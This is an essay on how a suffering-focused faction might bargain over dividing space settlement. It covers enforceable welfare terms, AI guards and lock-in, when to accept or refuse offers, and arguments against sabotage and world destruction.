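Forethought wants the guards to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, is well below one. In a civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars, the chance of failure around any one star would have to be far less than 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. This standard makes sense for a disaster such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that such a disaster is almost inevitable without extremely effective governance, because small chances add up over time across perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent actors.

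A lapse into cruelty harms only the region where it happens, so a party concerned with total suffering could accept less reliable safeguards. Suppose each of 20 billion galaxies has a one in a billion chance of abandoning the terms in any million years. Over 100 billion years, about 2 million galaxies would do so, or 0.01 percent of them. The increase in suffering would be negligible if these galaxies became no worse than they would have been without terms, but if they became 1,000 times worse than that, they could add as many as 10 units of suffering, about as much as would remain in all the other galaxies under the terms.

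Identical guards could all share the same bug. Forethought suggests building them to different designs, but using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and one flawed design could be enough for a disaster that spreads everywhere. If each design has a 1 percent chance of being useless against suffering, using one design everywhere creates a 1 percent chance that every region loses its protection, while using a hundred leaves an average of 1 percent of regions unprotected. A party that cares only about the expected amount of suffering would be indifferent, and a cautious one would prefer the variety.

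The parties might disagree more about when the guards should stop. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and galaxies have drifted out of contact, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. The vast majority of lives might come after that, in which case only a small share of people would live under surveillance. Forethought acknowledges that this plan would not prevent suffering risks. A suffering-focused party would therefore want the guards to keep working throughout the period when most minds exist, and people who value privacy would probably demand large concessions in return.

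The payload works best against cheating and worst when people later change their minds about what suffers. If the guards leave with a wrong list of protected systems, the mistake spreads to every region. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the guards new rules, for example after a vote. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a probe could build radio telescopes at its destination to receive further instructions. But the most distant settlements would eventually be out of range, and anyone who gained control of the updates could weaken the rules. The party could ask for a procedure that makes it easier to add a protected system than to remove one.

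The guards could also work out for themselves which new systems suffer, but they would then need much more discretion than Forethought wants to give them. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### Whether AI could make contracts binding

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about enforcement. In their Forethought essay on compromise, they expect that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would let parties trade without trusting each other. MacAskill's Forethought essay on lasting effects draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to explain how this might work.

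A government that wanted to make a constitution permanent would train an AI system to understand it and aim to enforce it, then give the system the power to do so, perhaps through robots that serve as police and soldiers. It would store copies of the system in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all military and police AI systems on both sides were aligned with it.

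Storing a copy partly addresses Tomasik's doubt that anyone can preserve the goals of complex systems that go on learning for billions of years, because a stored copy doesn't learn and so doesn't drift. But somebody has to keep consulting it and acting on its answers, and much more capable successors might be able to fool it. It would also know nothing about minds invented after it was stored. Madison and Hamilton, for example, could explain what they meant by a clause, but they would be little help in deciding whether a language model has feelings.

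The treaty version depends on future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Even with these advances, MacAskill claims only that it would be possible "in principle at least". *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems could bind themselves and describes various practical problems with these mechanisms. Forethought says perfect reliability is out of reach today, but that backups, error correction and formally verified software may make it achievable.

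Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof might show that a guard program never lets an unapproved algorithm run, but not that the approved algorithms are painless, because nobody knows how to write "does not suffer" as a specification. The work on lock-in therefore gives some reason to think a fixed set of rules could last for a very long time, but much less reason to think the rules would keep protecting the right systems.

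Owners might also bind themselves by altering their own preferences. MacAskill expects that people will probably be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, including a preference never to change them. An owner could choose never to want to break the terms, which would reassure the other parties if they could inspect the result. But an owner could also choose to remain certain that software can't suffer, whatever anyone later discovered.

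### What outsiders can check, and what has to come first

Outsiders could check only a few of the demands with telescopes. The judgements below assume that nobody finds a way to tell from a distance what a computer is running.

| Demand | What it would take to check |
| --- | --- |
| No deliberate cruelty | Access to computers and prisons |
| No seeding of planets | Control of launches, since the probes may be too small to see |
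| No new wild ecosystems | Telescopes in the same galaxy, which could look for changes in a planet's air |
| No suffering in games and nature simulations | Access to computers |
| Painless software, with exceptions | Access to computers, and to the committee's records |
| No farming that makes animals suffer | Access to farms |
| No suffering in research and planning simulations | Access to computers that owners have most reason to keep secret |

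Outsiders could also estimate how much computing a region does from the heat its computers give off, so the party could monitor a limit on total computing without anyone's permission. A limit that cut computing by 90 percent would remove about 90 percent of the digital suffering, but it would also remove about 90 percent of what the owner wanted the region for. Trading territory for such a limit would therefore gain the party nothing over keeping its own galaxies empty. To get more for its territory, the party must be able to tell painful programs from painless ones, so somebody has to look inside the computers.

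Owners will be most willing to admit a guard or a watcher before they have anything to defend. Once they hold a star system that nobody can conquer, they can refuse, and the party can only offer them more territory to change their minds. The right of access therefore has to be part of the original deal, along with the procedure for updating the list of protected systems. The ban on seeding planets has to come even earlier, before anyone can afford to launch microbes. Forethought would still let spacecraft leave without a guard if they travel very slowly or can't copy themselves.

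## Whether to accept, hold out or refuse

A suffering-focused party can judge an offer in four steps:

1. Estimate how much suffering would occur if it refused. This depends mainly on whether the others would settle space anyway.
2. Estimate how much would occur if it signed, counting only the reductions that owners would really make and only the kind of suffering that its view gives priority to.
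3. Allow for anything else it values and would have to give up, such as happy lives in its own region.
4. If signing still looks better, ask whether the chance of a better offer justifies the risk of ending up with none.

Suppose a party with 5 percent of the resources could choose one of three offers. The first is a split with no welfare terms. The second is a split with welfare terms that are easy for owners to meet: they give up deliberate cruelty, the seeding of planets, new wild ecosystems and suffering in games. The third offers stronger terms that also cover software, farming and research, but the party must give up all its territory in exchange.

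Suppose also that the less demanding terms remove 20 percent of all suffering but 70 percent of the suffering beyond a lexical threshold, because people who set out to torment minds probably cause much of the worst agony. The strong terms remove 90 percent of both. These percentages are invented. As before, suffering would total 100 if others owned everything and accepted no terms.

| Offer | All suffering left | Extreme suffering left |
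| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare split | 95 | 95 |
| Cheap terms, party keeps its territory | 76 | 28.5 |
| Strong terms, party gives up its territory | 10 | 10 |

Fighting on would leave an average of 95 by either measure, so a bare split is worth accepting only if nothing better is likely and a war would make things worse.

For an absolute negative utilitarian, the strong terms are easily the best offer if owners obey them. If owners with three-quarters of the resources secretly ignored them, the terms would remove only 22.5 percent of the suffering. The party would then do slightly better by keeping its territory and accepting the less demanding terms, assuming owners obeyed those because they required so little.

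A party with a lexical-threshold view should also choose the strong terms, unless the exemptions are too generous. If the committee that grants them let owners continue the most painful kinds of training, the strong terms might remove only 60 percent of the extreme suffering, leaving 40 units, compared with 28.5 under the cheap terms. The strong terms are worth the territory only if they remove more than 71.5 percent of extreme suffering.

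For a weak negative utilitarian, the choice depends on how much suffering there is to prevent. One that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, and would fill its own region with happy lives, should take the strong terms if 1 percent of experience elsewhere would be negative. If the figure is below about three-quarters of a percent, it should take the weaker terms that let it keep its territory. With a weight of four to one, the threshold is about 2 percent.

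### Holding out for more

Suppose the party can accept the weaker terms now, or hold out for the strong ones and risk getting no deal. An absolute negative utilitarian would gain 66 units if it held out and succeeded, and lose 19 if it failed, so it should hold out if its chance of success is above 22 percent. The lexical-threshold party would gain only 18.5 units or lose 66.5, so it should hold out only if its chance is above 78 percent.

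A bare split is a much weaker reason to stop negotiating. If failing to reach a deal would be no worse than the split, even a tiny chance of getting the strong terms justifies holding out. If failure would start a war that added 2 units of suffering, a chance of a little over 2 percent would still be enough. The party could instead accept the split and try to trade its galaxies for terms later, but by then settled owners could refuse to let inspectors in.

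Haggling over how many galaxies to give up for the strong terms makes less sense. If complying uses 1 percent of the owners' resources, they might accept 190 million galaxies instead of the full billion. Keeping the other 810 million empty would reduce the remaining suffering from 10 units to 9.6. An absolute negative utilitarian should not ask for this reduction in galaxies if asking has even a 0.5 percent chance of making the deal fail, unless they need the territory to enforce the terms.

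### If the best outcome is that nobody settles space

An absolute negative utilitarian would prefer that nobody settle space, because suffering would then be limited to Earth and wherever else life already exists. None of these offers includes that outcome.

But refusing to sign does not usually keep the universe empty. Suppose that refusing has some chance of stopping settlement for good, and otherwise leads to no deal. Refusing is then better than the strong terms only if that chance is above 89 percent, better than the cheap terms only if it is above 20 percent, and better than a bare split at any chance above zero. A party with 5 percent of the resources could hope for a chance above 89 percent only if it had a veto, for example under a treaty that let nobody leave until everyone agreed.

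On the absolute view, someone with a secure veto should refuse all three offers. A weak negative utilitarian who expects 1 percent of experience to be negative would not want to use the veto, because there would be 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, more than the ten needed to outweigh it.

Even a permanent ban on human settlement might not keep space empty. Vinding notes that aliens, or a species that evolves on Earth after humans, might settle the same part of the universe and cause more suffering than humans would have. He also describes a bias that makes complete prevention look better than it is. People are more eager to help ten individuals out of twenty than ten out of a hundred, although the number helped is the same. Reducing suffering from 95 units to 10 prevents more than eight times as much as reducing it from 10 to none, although the second would feel like total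 success.

### The world-destruction objection

Critics ask why a negative utilitarian who thinks an empty universe is best would not empty the inhabited part too. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Since everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, the ruler would have a duty to use it on negative utilitarian grounds. Smart thought we would surely call using it wicked.

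Smart was criticising Karl Popper's negative version of utilitarianism, which Popper had paired with two principles requiring people to tolerate the tolerant and to prevent tyranny. The "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and the world-exploder would leave no long run. He also thought that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to let it override the other two principles.

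Many suffering-focused views escape the objection because they include other duties. Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Vinding quotes, holds that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being to suffer lifelong torture, but he is certain that it is wrong to seek to destroy sentient life, even painlessly. Clark Wolf suggests that a duty not to kill could override the duty to relieve suffering. Knutsson and Vinding (2024) add in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that being destroyed may be bad for those destroyed, even if nothing in life is positively good.

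Strict negative utilitarians need a different reply. Knutsson argues that traditional (classical) utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher, even if Earth had become a paradise without any suffering.

Knutsson finds this implication worse than the one Smart described. Killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to make room for happier ones lacks that justification. A traditional utilitarian might answer that killing everyone without replacing them is more feasible, so negative utilitarianism is more dangerous in practice. Knutsson doubts this because he considers advanced AI one of the likelier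 causes of human extinction, and such an AI might then fill space with new minds, which a negative utilitarian has strong reason to fear.

The parallel is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian who thinks Smart's case settles the matter. It does not answer critics who reject both theories because neither rules out killing everyone. In a negotiation over the future, other parties would have reason to ask both the suffering minimiser and the bliss maximiser for firm guarantees that they will leave existing people alone.

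### Why suffering-focused writers reject sabotage

A real faction would not have Smart's perfect weapon. Vinding argues that any attempt to end life on Earth would probably backfire, because it would damage stability and cooperation and turn people against those who care about suffering. Gloor thinks that even a very large catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, would have about an 80 to 90 percent chance of only delaying space settlement. In that case, the survivors' descendants would settle space, and their history might have made them less humane.

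Vinding quotes a similar point from an anonymous FAQ on negative utilitarianism: the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and one that goes terribly wrong. In the example above, these differences are 10 and 85 units. If the party tried sabotage and failed to stop settlement, it could lose the strong terms, and with them most of the good it could do.

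Gloor also shows that a policy of sabotage would set allies against each other. He imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. They discuss it but still disagree. If different values justified sabotage, so would this disagreement about facts, and each would have reason to wreck the other's work.

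Vinding recommends an absolute rule against trying to destroy the world, even for people who only want to minimise suffering. He cites Mayerfeld's warning that people who treat moral principles as rules of thumb will break them whenever their calculations favour it, and that self-interest distorts those calculations. Groups may be more prone to this than individuals. Knutsson doesn't think such rules fully answer the philosophical objection, because an act that a well-chosen rule forbids could still be right in theory.

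Other parties also have to believe that the suffering minimisers will keep to the rule. A faction that kept sabotage as an option would probably not be invited to the negotiations, and its neighbours would resist giving it a role in any inspection scheme. The suffering minimisers should assure others that they won't use sabotage without asking for anything in return, since demanding concessions for not attacking would be extortion.

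### The case for waiting

Caleb Peppiatt proposes a peaceful way to avoid the danger in *The Case Against The Stars*, which he wrote during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. He argues that one ought not to take an action now if it meets four conditions:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, meaning that the probability is reliably above zero even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
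- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- People can postpone the action without losing comparable benefits.

He thinks starting to settle other star systems meets all four. His examples of irreversible steps include sending microbes to distant planets, launching von Neumann probes and founding independent colonies that could expand further. He exempts settlement within the Solar System because he thinks people could govern it more reliably. His conclusion is also temporary, since settlement could begin once people had demonstrated robust limits on the suffering it might cause.

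Other people would see a long delay as a serious loss. Vinding reports Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support 10<sup>60</sup> years of human life if minds ran on computers. Someone who thinks most of those years would be good will count a permanent halt as the loss of almost everything of value. *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle* makes the more limited argument that investment in space technology can be justified, and even desirable, if prudence guides it and the motive is not to escape Earth or find a substitute for it. This is compatible with Peppiatt's argument if prudence includes waiting for safeguards.

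The fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy. If everyone waits, they may lose little, since they would still have billions of years to settle. But if only the suffering-focused party waits, settlement goes ahead without it. The others might then take its 5 percent as well, raising suffering from 95 units to 100. The party would also have no say in what the first probes carried, so it could lose its best chance to build in enforceable limits.

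Peppiatt's argument is therefore a better reason to propose a moratorium on space settlement than to leave the negotiations. The party could ask everyone to stay within the Solar System until inspectors can check what computers are running. It could agree in advance on the tests that would end the moratorium, so that people who value settlement need not fear a permanent ban. If safeguards passed those tests, the third condition would no longer hold, and the argument would give the party no reason to refuse.

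### Reasons to accept an imperfect deal

The case for signing may be stronger than the arithmetic suggests, because accepting an imperfect deal can bring benefits outside the deal. Some depend on how much power the party has.

One reason to cooperate is reciprocity. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that if suffering reducers promote cooperation, which benefits everyone, others may do them favours in return. Vinding adds that in Axelrod's repeated games, when players sometimes make mistakes, they do better by forgiving about a tenth of apparent betrayals. But a party with little power can't rely on others to return its favours. If it gives up all its territory in a single deal, those who receive the territory may never need anything from it again. Reciprocity is more useful before the division, while factions still need one another's votes, research and support.

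Reputation matters more to a small party than a large one, because a small party has to persuade people it can't force. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that friendliness and a willingness to compromise make people more likely to join a movement and less likely to take revenge on it. Revenge would be especially dangerous to suffering minimisers, since anyone who wanted to hurt them could do so by creating suffering.

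However, a reputation for accepting anything would be a disadvantage. Owners who know that a party will accept any improvement have no reason to offer more than the minimum. Vinding warns that conformity and fear of confrontation can make people too accommodating when they cooperate. He also notes in his book that people tend to trust those who follow firm principles more than those who calculate consequences case by case. Trading one moral aim for another may look like selling out. A small party might therefore do best to announce a few conditions it will never give up, such as a ban on torture, and be flexible about the rest.

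Moral uncertainty is a reason to compromise even for a party with no power. Someone who is 80 percent confident in a suffering-focused view should want a deal that also does fairly well if that view is wrong. Strong terms that leave room for bliss meet that need better than an empty universe would. The other owners also have reason to compromise under moral uncertainty, which may help a weak party more than anything it can offer them. A total utilitarian who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that extreme suffering can't be outweighed has a reason to accept welfare terms without getting anything in return. Tomasik also thinks cooperation would slow AI arms races and leave more time for reflection before people make irreversible decisions.

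The last reason to cooperate comes from Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, which concerns agents whose decisions are correlated. Knutsson uses it to argue against killing everyone. If you act in ways that others abhor, you should expect more agents like you, elsewhere in the universe, to act in ways that you abhor. A single choice may change your estimate only slightly, but the effect could still be large if enough agents face high-stakes decisions.

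A party that is weak in one region still has some reason to treat other values generously. In some distant places, suffering minimisers may hold most of the power and bliss maximisers very little. If suffering minimisers compromise where they are strong, that is some evidence that bliss maximisers do the same where they are strong. Suffering minimisers care about what happens even in places no signal can reach, so they gain from compromise there, whereas someone who cares only about one region would not.

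The argument is less useful in an actual negotiation, because a weak party's willingness to sign may be poor evidence of how powerful agents behave. Accepting bad terms because of this argument alone would be unwise.

### Victims who are not at the table

Some people might refuse even the strong terms because the minds that would still suffer have not agreed to them. Knutsson and Vinding think it matters morally whether victims accept their suffering. Some victims judge that nothing could make up for it, while others, such as animals, can't form a judgement at all. They cite the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson's principle that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives when this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. A treaty that gives owners galaxies and leaves some minds in agony can seem to violate this principle.

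Signing might also make the party complicit. In Vinding's retelling of Le Guin's story, some citizens leave Omelas because they refuse to benefit from a child's suffering. Signing seems comparable to choosing to stay.

But walking away doesn't free the child. The suffering-focused party would also be signing to reduce suffering, from 95 units to 10 in the example, rather than to gain happiness for itself. The victims have consented to neither amount. Vinding argues that people judge harmful omissions too leniently. Many who would never take a hundred dollars in exchange for a stranger's torture feel free to keep a hundred dollars that could have prevented it, though the victim suffers just as much either way. A party that refuses in order to avoid complicity makes a similar mistake, because it fails to prevent 85 units of suffering.

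This answer assumes that the suffering would have occurred anyway. If the party could stop settlement by refusing to sign, signing would permit suffering it could have prevented, and the charge of complicity would be fair. The territory it gives up raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Those galaxies would otherwise have stayed empty, but under the strong terms they would contain about half a unit of suffering. The minds suffering there could complain that the party traded that territory away. On a view that only adds up suffering, the much larger reduction elsewhere justifies the trade. Someone who accepts Ohlsson's principle as an absolute rule might refuse to give up any territory without a guarantee that nobody there will suffer unbearably, and settle for weaker terms elsewhere.

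The wording of the agreement can also matter. The party can promise not to use force to stop the remaining suffering without declaring that suffering acceptable. It can also reserve the right to keep arguing, to offer further trades and to speak for kinds of minds not yet recognised as sentient. It should be much more reluctant to sign a clause that forbids all of this, or one that requires it to run painful systems itself.
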